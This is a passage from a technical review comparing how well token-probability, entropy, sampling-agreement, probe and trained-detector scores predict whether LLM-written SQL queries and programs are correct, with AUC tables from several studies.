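The mean rises from 0.78 to 0.96 and the product from 0.03 to 0.72. The first column name, which is the most important choice, has the lowest remaining probability.

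Merging the probabilities of queries is harder when they differ in order than when they differ in spelling. After writing `SELECT a,`, the model computes how likely `b` is to come next, but not how likely `a` would have been after `SELECT b,`. Entezari Maleki and colleagues add up the probabilities of the variants that appear in the list of candidate tokens at each position, which can only approximate the probability of the reordered query.

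The test used queries from four models, and each model scored its own output. For comparison, the table also gives the AUC for agreement among the execution results of several sampled queries.

| Benchmark and score | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek 6.7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, syntax-aware mean | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.831 | 0.799 |
| BIRD, syntax-aware product | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.814 | 0.753 |
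| BIRD, plain mean | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.766 |
| BIRD, plain product | 0.724 | 0.678 | 0.724 | 0.723 |
| BIRD, agreement | 0.674 | 0.665 | 0.763 | 0.712 |
| Spider, syntax-aware mean | 0.650 | 0.581 | 0.689 | 0.651 |
| Spider, syntax-aware product | 0.717 | 0.653 | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| Spider, plain mean | 0.631 | 0.584 | 0.684 | 0.618 |
| Spider, plain product | 0.681 | 0.630 | 0.772 | 0.705 |
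| Spider, agreement | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.718 | 0.683 |

On BIRD, the syntax-aware mean improved on the plain mean by 0.034 to 0.079. A simpler version that keeps only table names, column names and the values in conditions scored 0.767 to 0.785. This was better than the plain mean but slightly worse than the syntax-aware mean, which also keeps the operators and keywords that affect the result.

When the researchers removed one step at a time, using GPT-3.5's queries on BIRD, they found that dropping tokens helped most. But the reported fall of 5.7% without that step is oddly large. Starting from 0.791, it leaves 0.734 if it means percentage points and about 0.746 if it is relative. Both are below the 0.749 from the plain mean, which uses none of the steps. Either merging spellings does harm unless the uninformative tokens are gone, or the ablation differed in some way from the main test. The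 ranking of the steps is plausible, but the reported sizes of their effects may be unreliable.

The high AUCs on BIRD also depend on excluding queries that fail to run. The extended version of the paper repeats the test for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek with those queries included. The AUCs on BIRD then drop to 0.681 and 0.638 for the syntax-aware mean, 0.630 and 0.597 for the plain mean, and 0.573 and 0.511 for the plain product. On Spider they hardly change. Both models apparently gave high probabilities to many invalid BIRD queries. The higher AUCs apply to users who run each query first, since they will catch the invalid ones anyway, and the lower AUCs apply to users who need a score before running the query.

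### Why averaging lost in one study and won in the other

On BIRD, the plain mean beat the plain product for all four of Entezari Maleki and colleagues' models, and lost to it for all four of Ramachandran and Sarawagi's. With about 1,500 queries, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation for eight comparisons that split so neatly. The conflict looks different once Spider is included. This table shows how far the product's AUC was above the arithmetic mean's, averaged over the four models in each study:

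| Study | Spider | BIRD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Sarawagi | +0.19 | +0.06 | −0.13 |
| Entezari Maleki and colleagues | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

In both studies, the product does worse relative to the mean on BIRD than on Spider, and by a similar amount. Query length is a plausible reason. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found that 19% of Spider queries and 83% of BIRD queries have 26 tokens or more, and in a long query, many token probabilities slightly below 1 can make the product low even when the query is correct. But length can't explain why the product does about 0.1 better relative to the mean in the earlier study on both benchmarks, because the two studies used the same questions.

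The clearest difference is that Entezari Maleki and colleagues scored each query with the probabilities of the model that wrote it, while Ramachandran and Sarawagi used other models' probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues provide a useful check because they had the same two Llama models score queries those models had written for the same BIRD questions.

| Scoring model | Product, queries by GPT and CodeS | Product, its own queries |
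|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.746 | 0.691 |
| Llama 70B | 0.747 | 0.665 |

A second model may help catch errors because it is less likely to misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the query. However, other differences also affect the comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues generated up to 20 outputs per question and kept the one with the highest product, which narrows the range of scores. The errors to be found also differ, because different models wrote the queries.

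Combining queries from two models may have raised the AUCs in the earlier study too. CodeS was right much less often than the GPT model, and the paper gives one AUC for both. If Ramachandran and Sarawagi pooled the queries before computing it, a score that only ranked the GPT model's queries above those from CodeS would reach 0.61 on Spider and 0.64 on BIRD. The results for CodeS as a scorer fit this explanation. CodeS probably assigns higher probabilities to its own queries than to the GPT model's, although its own are more often wrong, and its product and mean scores had the lowest AUCs of the four scoring models on both benchmarks.

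The studies also used different prompts. Ramachandran and Sarawagi gave BIRD's evidence to the models that wrote the queries but not to the models that scored them. If the evidence says that a normal test result is below 250, a scoring model without it will give the number 250 a low probability even in a correct query. This adds noise to every formula, and it is hard to say which one it affects most. Entezari Maleki and colleagues' printed prompt has no evidence either, but they used the same prompt for writing and scoring, and it included three sample rows from each table. Failing queries do not explain the difference in results, since the mean beat the product on BIRD with or without them.

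The change of scoring model is the best supported of these explanations, but nobody has compared the formulas on one set of queries scored both by the model that wrote them and by a different model. Until someone does, a developer who has only the writing model's logprobs should expect results closer to those of Entezari Maleki and colleagues, and should test both formulas on a few hundred labelled queries.

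### Newer models and stricter labels

In the most recent test, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (September 2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues drew 50 queries per question from four open models specialised for SQL, two of them built on Qwen3. They used the 508 questions in Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider. They averaged the length-normalised log-probability over all 50 queries and compared this score with self-consistency, the share of queries that return the most common result.

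They also used two kinds of labels. For the usual kind, they ran each query on the one database that comes with the benchmark. For the stricter kind, they ran it on a test suite of 24 to 59 further versions of that database with different contents, and the query had to match the reference on all of them.

| Model | Log-probability, usual labels | Self-consistency, usual labels | Log-probability, strict labels | Self-consistency, strict labels |
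|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 0.711 | 0.846 | 0.682 | 0.743 |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 0.740 | 0.838 | 0.681 | 0.754 |
| OmniSQL-32B | 0.651 | 0.834 | 0.657 | 0.782 |
| XiYanSQL-32B | 0.704 | 0.668 | 0.719 | 0.653 |

The log-probability figures are in line with Richardson's 0.669 on BIRD and well above the near-chance results that Bouchard and colleagues got for SQL written by Gemini 2.5. But these log-probability figures come from small specialised models, so they don't show how well the scores would work for leading general models. Most providers of those models no longer return logprobs.

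Self-consistency was clearly better for three of the four models, though the usual labels exaggerate its lead. These labels depend on the same database used to determine which samples agree, so different queries that happen to return the same rows can raise the agreement and also be labeled correct. With strict labels, the lead for the three models shrank from 0.10–0.18 to 0.06–0.13.

XiYanSQL was the most accurate of the four models, and the only one for which log-probability did better than agreement among samples. In a pilot on ordinary Spider questions, all 20 of its samples returned the same result for 465 of 500 questions. Agreement can't rank such queries because it gives them all the same score, but their log-probabilities still differ.

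Stricter labels are not necessarily more accurate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues asked two SQL experts to judge 1,028 answers from two of the models without seeing the labels. The experts agreed on whether the answer was correct in 97.9% of cases. For XiYanSQL, they judged 17.7% of the answers that passed the test suite to be wrong, and only 36.8% of those that failed it. Some of the other test-suite failures came from ambiguous questions or faulty reference queries.

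By these figures, a detector that flagged exactly the answers the experts called wrong would have an AUC against the strict labels of only 0.5 + (0.368 − 0.177) / 2 = 0.60 for XiYanSQL, and 0.61 for Kwai-AutoSQL-32B. A score can therefore have a higher AUC than this detector if it better predicts whether a query will match the reference. The experts judged only answers to Spider-Realistic questions, so the gap could be smaller or larger on BIRD.

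## Probability scores for program code

The tests on whole SQL queries can't show whether their results are specific to SQL. In May 2026, Bouchard and colleagues at CVS Health tested the same scores on Python, Java and SQL. The scores performed near chance on SQL but were useful on Python, sometimes for the same model.

### Five models and three languages

The researchers gave 1,711 problems to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5. The 1,055 Python problems come from LiveCodeBench. The 386 Java problems are translated from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners. The 270 SQL problems come from LiveSQLBench and range from simple lookups in one table to complex joins. The researchers checked the Python and Java programs with unit tests and the SQL queries against a reference result.

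| Language and model | Correct | Length-normalised probability | Minimum probability | Minimum token negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.580 | 0.762 | 0.770 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.691 | 0.773 | 0.766 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.797 |
| Python, GPT-4o | 56% | 0.729 | 0.705 | 0.768 |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
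| Java, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 0.588 | 0.618 | 0.644 |
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.652 |
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.674 |
| Java, GPT-4o | 57% | 0.638 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| Java, GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 0.572 | 0.599 | 0.632 |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 0.529 | 0.602 | 0.623 |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 0.554 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24% | 0.658 | 0.641 | 0.712 |
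| SQL, GPT-4o | 29% | 0.646 | 0.679 | 0.706 |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.687 |

The length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, had an AUC of 0.580 to 0.761 on Python, 0.551 to 0.638 on Java and 0.529 to 0.678 on SQL. On SQL, the 95% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash include 0.5. But the probability was also a weak predictor for Pro on Python, so the AUC depends on the model as well as the language.

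Pro's length-normalised probability had an AUC of only 0.580 on Python, but it had the lowest calibration error in the study, 0.015, because its average happened to be close to Pro's 91% accuracy.

Bouchard and colleagues report no results for the plain product, which was the best formula in Ramachandran and Sarawagi's SQL tests. The product might have done better than the geometric mean here.

### The least certain position

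The last column of the table is a score based on entropy. To compute minimum token negentropy:

1. At each position, take the K most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities p₁ to p_K so that they add up to 1.
2. Compute their entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ.
3. Divide the entropy by log K and subtract the result from 1. This gives 1 if the model was certain of one token and 0 if all K tokens were equally likely.
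4. Use the lowest value at any position as the score for the whole program.

Suppose K is 2 and a model writing a 200-token program gives `<` a probability of 0.50 and `<=` a probability of 0.45 in a loop condition. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.53 and 0.47, and the negentropy at that position is 0.002. If negentropy averages 0.98 over the other 199 positions, the average for the whole program is 0.975, which is only slightly lower. The minimum is 0.002, so it shows the model's uncertainty about the operator much more clearly than the average does.

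Minimum token negentropy was the best score computed from a single output in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. On SQL, its AUC ranged from 0.623 to 0.712. Minimum probability was best in two of the other three combinations, so a score based on one token position was best in 14 of the 15. On average, the AUC of minimum negentropy was 0.06 higher than that of average negentropy and 0.02 higher than that of minimum probability. The gains varied widely; on Python, minimum negentropy beat average negentropy by 0.188 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.003 for GPT-4o-mini.

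*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested the same idea on open models. One of its scores averages the five highest token entropies in a program, in case a single spike is only noise. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a multilingual version of the HumanEval exercises, the AUCs were:

| Score | C++ | Java | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.543 | 0.624 | 0.510 | 0.582 |
| Highest entropy | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
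| Mean of the five highest | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.673 | 0.625 |

The five-position score was barely better than the single highest entropy, but both beat the mean in every language.

Comments may be another reason why averages do badly on programs. When the researchers computed the five-position score for Qwen3-14B from comments alone, its AUC was 0.375, meaning that the model's confidence in its comments tended to be lower in correct programs than in wrong ones. However, leaving comments out did not help, as the AUC was 0.716 for code alone and 0.728 with comments included.

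### Does SQL's syntax explain its low scores?

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's strict syntax makes a model confident in both right and wrong queries. If so, token probabilities should be higher for SQL than for Python, and the largest drops in AUC should occur where token probabilities increase most.

The paper doesn't report average token probabilities, but its calibration tables allow an estimate. If a score is too high throughout its range, its average equals its calibration error plus the share of correct outputs, and the paper reports both. For the probability margin, the average gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, this sum is 0.96 to 0.97 on SQL for the three Gemini models and at most 0.93 on Python. Token confidence was indeed higher on SQL for these models, and the margin's AUC was lower there for all three.

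Higher confidence doesn't explain why GPT-4o's AUC fell from 0.749 on Python to 0.616 on SQL. Its average margin was nearly the same on both, at about 0.89 on Python and 0.88 on SQL.

Minimum token negentropy performed worst on Java, with an average AUC of 0.651, compared with 0.676 on SQL and 0.776 on Python. Java has a lot of fixed text, such as class declarations, and its average margins were also high, from 0.94 to 0.96. The idea that averages are less informative for any language with a lot of predictable text fits the data better than an explanation specific to SQL. *Code Is More Than Text* reports AUCs near 0.5 for C++ and Go, which shows that averaged scores can fail to predict correctness even without SQL's syntax.

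The three languages also came with different problems, which may matter more than syntax. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the five-position score for Qwen3-14B had an AUC of 0.813 on introductory contest problems and 0.570 on MBPP, both in Python. Bouchard and colleagues took their Java problems from MBPP, so the low Java figures may come from the exercises. The exercises could also explain why all five of their models solved about half of the Java problems, although their accuracy on Python ranged from 51% to 91%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MBPP rose from 54% to 98% when it was given an outline of the reference solution. An outline helps with any problem, but such a large rise suggests that many failures come from exercises that don't make clear what the program should do, in which case a model may assign high probability to code that does the wrong thing.

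The Gemini models' averages give some support to the syntax explanation, but syntax does not account for the whole gap between Python and SQL. A proper test would have one model answer the same questions about the same data in both languages, which neither group did.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Bouchard and colleagues' best results came from comparing several programs. For functional entropy, a model writes ten more answers to the same problem at a temperature of 1.0. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decides which of the 11 programs would give the same output for every valid input. It compares each program with one representative of each existing group, and a program that matches none starts a new group. The score is

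1 + Σ P(C) log P(C) / log 11,

where P(C) is the share of programs in group C and the sum runs over all groups. If the groups contain eight, two and one programs, the score is 0.68. It is 1 if all 11 programs are equivalent and 0 if they all differ.

This score applies to the problem rather than to any one program, so the original answer in the example gets 0.68 whether it is in the group of eight or on its own. A simpler score, the share of new programs equivalent to the original, would be 0.7 in the first case and 0 in the second. The two scores did about equally well on Python, but functional entropy did better on SQL for all five models.

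The table compares functional entropy with a self-check, scored by the probability that the model gives to "True".

| Language and score | Pro | Flash | Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, functional entropy | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.859 |
| Python, self-check | 0.815 | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.752 |
| Java, functional entropy | 0.662 | 0.628 | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
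| Java, self-check | 0.616 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.640 |
| SQL, functional entropy | 0.745 | 0.674 | 0.745 | 0.775 | 0.840 |
| SQL, self-check | 0.695 | 0.647 | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.687 |

Functional entropy or one of two closely related scores had the highest AUC in 11 of the 15 combinations. On average, functional entropy's AUC was about 0.08 higher than that of minimum token negentropy on Python and SQL, but only 0.02 higher on Java.

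The method depends on the judge. An earlier version for ordinary text groups answers with a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one sentence implies another. On Python and SQL, that classifier put all 11 programs in one group for more than 80% of the problems, and the resulting entropy predicted correctness at near-chance levels in nearly every case.

The researchers checked the judge by running the programs. On Python, all members gave identical outputs in 96.1% of groups. On SQL, the researchers tested only whether all members of a group passed or all failed, which was true of 93.1% and 96.7% of groups for the two models checked. The judge more often erred by separating equivalent programs, which affected 10% to 18% of the Python programs that gave matching outputs and up to 45% of the correct SQL queries. These errors make a model look less certain than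 it is, and SQL-specific rules for recognising equivalent queries might reduce them.

Most of the cost comes from writing the extra programs. These are the average costs for 1,000 problems:

| Model and language | One answer each | Ten more answers each | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Python | $4 | $36 | $2–10 |
| GPT-4o, SQL | $41 | $406 | $3–16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | $9 | $73 | $5–25 |
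| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SQL | $26 | $257 | $3–16 |

Generating five extra answers instead of ten would roughly halve the cost and usually lower the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. For GPT-4o on SQL, the self-check needed one extra call and had a higher AUC than functional entropy (0.818 compared with 0.775).

The extra answers can also improve an ordinary probability score. Averaging the length-normalised probability over all 11 answers raised its AUC for GPT-4o from 0.729 to 0.821 on Python and from 0.646 to 0.748 on SQL. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SQL, the AUC rose from 0.529 to 0.632. The average beat the single-answer score for all five models on Python and for four of the five on SQL. Liu, Qiao and colleagues averaged over 50 queries in their SQL tests, which may be one reason their log-probability results were well above chance.

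A developer who can run the code can also score it by how it behaves. In *Code Is More Than Text*, a model writes ten tests for its own program, and the score is the share of tests the program passes. For Qwen3-14B, this score had an AUC of 0.822 on HumanEval and 0.730 on MBPP. Computing it took 3.1 seconds per problem, compared with 2.3 for the five-position entropy and 7.1 for comparing the text of several sampled programs. *Code-MUE* (2026) describes a score based on executing sampled programs. This score tracked correctness more closely than a token-probability baseline in nearly all comparisons on four datasets and eight models.

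### What an earlier study found

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested three models from an older generation, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex and the open model CodeGen2. The models completed single lines in real Python projects (1,988 cases from DyPyBench), wrote short functions (164 from HumanEval and 880 from MBPP) and repaired one-line bugs (120 from Defects4J and 3,000 from SStuBs). An output counted as correct if it passed the project's or exercise's tests. SStuBs has no tests, so its repairs had to match the original fix exactly.

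The AUCs for the first two tasks were:

| Model and task | Product | Arithmetic mean | Output length | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, line completion | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Codex, line completion | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Codex, MBPP | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
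| CodeGen2, line completion | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| CodeGen2, HumanEval | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| CodeGen2, MBPP | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

For repairs, the product and the mean ranged from 0.52 to 0.66.

The length column helps show how much of the product's success is due to length, a question the SQL studies leave open. The paper describes a length score that rises with length, but its calibration figures fit only a score that is higher for shorter outputs, so an AUC above 0.5 here appears to mean that shorter outputs were more often correct. The product beat the mean by a wide margin only for GPT-3.5's functions, where length alone reached 0.64 and 0.61. Where length's AUC was close to chance, the two formulas did about equally well. For CodeGen2 on HumanEval, longer functions were more often correct, and the product fell below chance while the mean reached 0.67. At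 least on these tasks, the product's advantage over the mean seems to come from length. The product also captures information besides length, since Codex's product reached 0.70 on HumanEval, where length alone reached 0.51.

Token probabilities also predicted whether a completion would match the original programmer's line much better than whether it would work. After Platt scaling, the product of GPT-3.5's token probabilities had a Brier skill score of 0.38 when correctness meant matching the original line and 0.07 when it meant passing the tests. Codex and CodeGen2 showed the same gap. This is expected because models are trained to predict the text that people wrote. About half of GPT-3.5's completions that passed the tests did not match the original line. Only 52% of completions with an average token probability above 0.9 passed the tests.

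Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03 on average, but part of that improvement came from moving all the scores towards the average accuracy. Its fitted weights also transferred poorly between tasks. When Spiess and colleagues fitted them to the product of the token probabilities on line completion and applied them to function writing, the calibration error was 0.54, compared with 0.08 for weights fitted on function writing.

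Later work confirms that raw token probabilities are often badly calibrated for code. Bouchard and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.42 to 0.71 for the length-normalised probability on SQL. Self-checking changed most. It did little better than chance in many of the 2024 tests, but reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.83 on Python with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The newer models were still poor at checking their Java programs. Later work also tested minimum scores, which Spiess and colleagues did not, so their results for the product and the mean may understate how well a single output's token probabilities can predict correctness.

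### Probes compared with token probabilities

Since 2025, several groups have trained probes on a language model's activations to predict whether a program is correct. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) presented an early probe and noted that such a probe could warn of errors before the model finishes writing. To show that a probe adds information beyond token probabilities, a study needs to test both on the same outputs, and only some studies do.

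Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used the internal activations of four open models to predict whether programs were correct. For each task, they took the difference between the last-token activations for a correct and an incorrect program. From these differences they extracted a single direction, and they scored new programs by how far their activations lay along it. This score identified correct programs better than length-normalised log-probability or the model's stated confidence did.

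The comparison may have been unfair to log-probability. The correct program in each training pair was the benchmark's own solution, while a language model had written the incorrect one. If the test pairs had the same form, as the paper's worked example does, the incorrect program would tend to get the higher log-probability because it resembles a model's own writing. The direction might also distinguish programs by their source, not just their correctness.

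In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) give some reason for this doubt. They note that the first study's best accuracies ranged from 41% to 63% at picking the one correct program out of four, where guessing would get 25%. They then tried 576 combinations of settings and found no single best one. They also trained the direction on pairs of programs that differed only in one deliberately inserted bug. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use external software libraries, this direction separated such pairs with high accuracy, but that success did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. They did not repeat the comparison with log-probability.

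The 2025 study also used its direction to choose among several programs a model had written for the same task. On BigCodeBench, this raised the share of tasks solved by 51.1% on average over the model's direct answer. But picking a program at random raised it by 32.5%, so using the direction improved on random choice by roughly 14%.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test, because in each comparison the same model wrote both the right and the wrong programs. The programs compared were also attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty could not help either score. The paper tests Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, and DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that starts from masked positions and fills them in over many steps.

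| Model | Problems | Attempts | Probe | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56 | 448 | 0.677 | 0.703 (log-probability) |
| DiffuCoder | 19 | 95 | 0.842 | 0.838 (token entropy), 0.798 (log-probability with the program masked) |

The probe was slightly behind for one model and slightly ahead for the other, but with so few problems neither difference means much. The researchers also reported the result from the probe's best layer without a separate test set, which inflates the probe's score. The probe used only the difference between the average activations of passing and failing programs, and a more flexible classifier might do better. Apart from this comparison, the 0.703 result shows that log-probability can help choose between attempts at the same problem.

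Gros and Devanbu found that probes predicted the correctness of single lines of code clearly better than token probabilities did, though this advantage was much less reliable on unfamiliar sets of problems. Probes may therefore have a larger advantage in locating an error than in judging a whole program.

Some of the highest AUCs come from studies without a log-probability baseline. Klassert's thesis, for example, deliberately leaves out scores based on output probabilities. Its best AUC for whole programs on LiveCodeBench was 0.90, from a probe that used the activations at a single token. Probes that followed the activations across many tokens were not consistently better.

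In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first program would pass before the model had written anything. The probe used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and reached an AUC of 0.881 on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and removing its linear effect from the activations lowered the probe's AUC only to 0.842.

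This probe ran before any program existed, so it must have predicted how likely the model was to solve the task rather than detected a bug. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and Di Cicco does not report how well those labels alone would predict success. Much of Klassert's 0.90 might likewise reflect task difficulty, although the models differed. A score of this kind could help a developer send hard tasks to a stronger model before paying for a failed attempt. It can't help choose among several programs for the same task, because they share one prompt and would all get the same score.

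## Trained error detectors for SQL queries

A probe needs a model's activations, which closed models don't provide. Most trained detectors for SQL instead use the model's output probabilities, the text of the question and the query, or the contents of the database. Their published gains in AUC over a confidence score range from slightly below zero to 0.20. Much of this variation comes from the choice of confidence score used as the baseline.

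### Detectors that start from the model's uncertainty

Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, trained an early detector for models that translate ordinary language into code. It was a gradient-boosted tree model, like the one Hasson and Guo later used for single parts of a query. Its inputs covered three sources of uncertainty:

| Source | Measures |
|---|---|
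| The model | Log-probability of the output, its lowest token probability, its average log-probability, and how much the probabilities change when noise disturbs the network |
| The training data | How probable the request is, judging by the training requests, and how many unknown words it contains |
| The request | How much the probabilities of the ten best outputs differ, and the entropy of the model's predictions |

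To measure the effect of noise, the researchers ran the network 30 times. They either switched off a random tenth of its units on each run (dropout) or added small random numbers to its internal values (Gaussian noise). More variation in the output's probability between runs indicated greater uncertainty.

The researchers' two test sets, IFTTT and Django, contain no SQL. IFTTT contains automation rules, such as sending an email when a window opens, and Django contains lines of Python code with descriptions. The researchers reported the rank correlation between confidence and output quality instead of AUC. On IFTTT, the correlation was 0.477 for the model's probability alone and 0.625 for the detector. On Django, it was 0.694 for the probability alone and 0.793 for the detector.

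A Django output is simply right or wrong, so its correlation ρ can be converted to an AUC. If no two scores tie and p is the share of correct outputs, then

ρ = √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUC − 0.5).

With p = 0.537, the AUC was about 0.90 for the probability and 0.96 for the detector.

Much of that gain did not depend on training. On Django, sensitivity to Gaussian noise alone had a correlation of 0.78, close to the full detector's 0.793. On IFTTT, the detector led the best single measure more clearly, 0.625 to 0.59. Comparisons between the paper's tables are only approximate, because it gives two values for the plain probability on Django, 0.694 and 0.73.

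The inputs also overlap heavily. When Dong and colleagues removed every measure of model uncertainty, including the probability, the correlation fell only to 0.595 on IFTTT and 0.759 on Django. The detector could still use the entropy and the ten best outputs, which carry much of the same information.

A detector can also have a single input, like the entropy-based filter that Somov and Tutubalina fitted to labelled queries. They tried a threshold, a logistic regression and a Gaussian mixture, which assumes that the scores of right queries and wrong queries each follow a normal distribution. Logistic regression on one input works like Platt scaling, so the labels mainly help to choose a cut-off.

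The cut-off mattered a great deal. In all eight tests on fine-tuned Llama 3 models, the logistic regression rejected practically every correct query. The Gaussian mixture gave the best balance overall, but its value depended on how the test questions differed from the model's training data. For the queries of T5-3B, an older open model, the results were:

| What was new in the test | Correct answers without the filter | Errors caught | Correct answers with the filter |
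|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 70.9% | 81.6% | 26.5% |
| Query structures | 73.8% | 60.8% | 40.4% |
| Longer queries | 28.2% | 85.2% | 11.2% |
| Hospital questions, some unanswerable | 71.2% | 91.9% | 62.6% |

In the second and third rows, the databases were the same as in training, but the filter still rejected a large share of the correct queries. An unfamiliar kind of query can therefore be as much of a problem for the filter as an unfamiliar database. These results may be optimistic, because the researchers fitted the filter to labelled examples from the same shifted data, which a company facing a new kind of question would not have at first.

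On the hospital questions, the filter's AUC reached 0.93 for both T5 models, in large part because the unanswerable questions were easy to catch. The filter does not seem to have worked by penalising length, since its scores for T5's wrong queries showed no clear relation to query length.

### Counting how often each clause recurs

Clause counts let the extended Platt scaling of Liu and colleagues improve the ranking as well as the calibration. The method has five steps:

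1. Generate 20 queries for the question. Ten come from random sampling and ten from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial queries at each step.
2. Choose the query with the highest product of token probabilities as the answer.
3. Split the answer into clauses such as SELECT, FROM and WHERE.
4. For each clause, compute the share of the random samples that contain it, and the same share for the beam-search outputs.
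5. Combine these shares with the model's probability in a logistic regression, sigmoid(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ), using about 1,000 labelled queries to set the weights.

Suppose the model answers the shop owner with `SELECT SUM(gross) FROM orders`. All 20 queries contain `FROM orders`, so the regression receives shares of 1.0 and 1.0 for the FROM clause. Only five of the random samples and six of the beam-search outputs contain `SELECT SUM(gross)`, so the shares for the SELECT clause, which contains the error, are 0.5 and 0.6. In a real case from Spider, T5's query selected a shipment number instead of an invoice number, and its SELECT clause had a share of only 0.15.

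The clause counts raised the AUC in all four settings:

| Benchmark and model | Probability alone | With all clause counts | Random samples only | Beam search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5 3B | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.723 | 0.780 |
| Spider, Llama 8B | 0.712 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.719 |
| BIRD, Llama 8B | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| BIRD, Llama 70B | 0.665 | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.692 |

The gains range from 0.035 to 0.059. For the Llama models, ten random samples did about as well as all 20 queries. For T5, the gain came from beam search, and the random samples added almost nothing. A developer using a current general model would probably start with random samples, because such models are more like Llama than T5 and many providers don't offer beam search.

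Clause counts probably help the detector do more than recognise difficult queries, which tend to have more clauses. When queries were grouped by difficulty, with four levels in Spider and three in BIRD, adding the counts raised the AUC in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and level and left it unchanged in the other. For Llama 8B on BIRD's moderate questions, for example, the AUC rose from 0.621 to 0.708.

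One of BIRD's questions asks for the title of the most popular post by a certain user. Llama 70B's query was wrong, but its estimated probability of being correct after Platt scaling was 0.69. Adding the clause counts lowered that probability to 0.26. The researchers chose this example because the change was so large, which makes it a best case for the counts.

### Detectors that compare the question with the query

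*Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector whose only inputs are the question and the query. It does not use the model's probability. CodeBERT, a language model trained on several programming languages, converts the question and the query into numerical representations. Two graph networks combine these along the grammatical structure of the question and the syntax tree of the query, and a small neural network then estimates the probability that the query is correct.

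Such a detector needs many realistic errors to learn from. Chen and colleagues divided Spider's training databases into two halves, trained a text-to-SQL system on each half, and used it to write queries for the other. This produced between 19,000 and 20,500 labelled training queries for each of three systems, SmBoP, RESDSQL and NatSQL. They then tested the detectors on queries that fully trained versions of these systems wrote for Spider's development questions.

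| System that wrote the queries | Probability | Dropout | CodeBERT | CodeBERT with graph networks | Same, trained on another system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmBoP | 0.670 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.817 | 0.771, 0.782 |
| RESDSQL | 0.762 | 0.767 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807, 0.810 |
| NatSQL | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.836, 0.857 |

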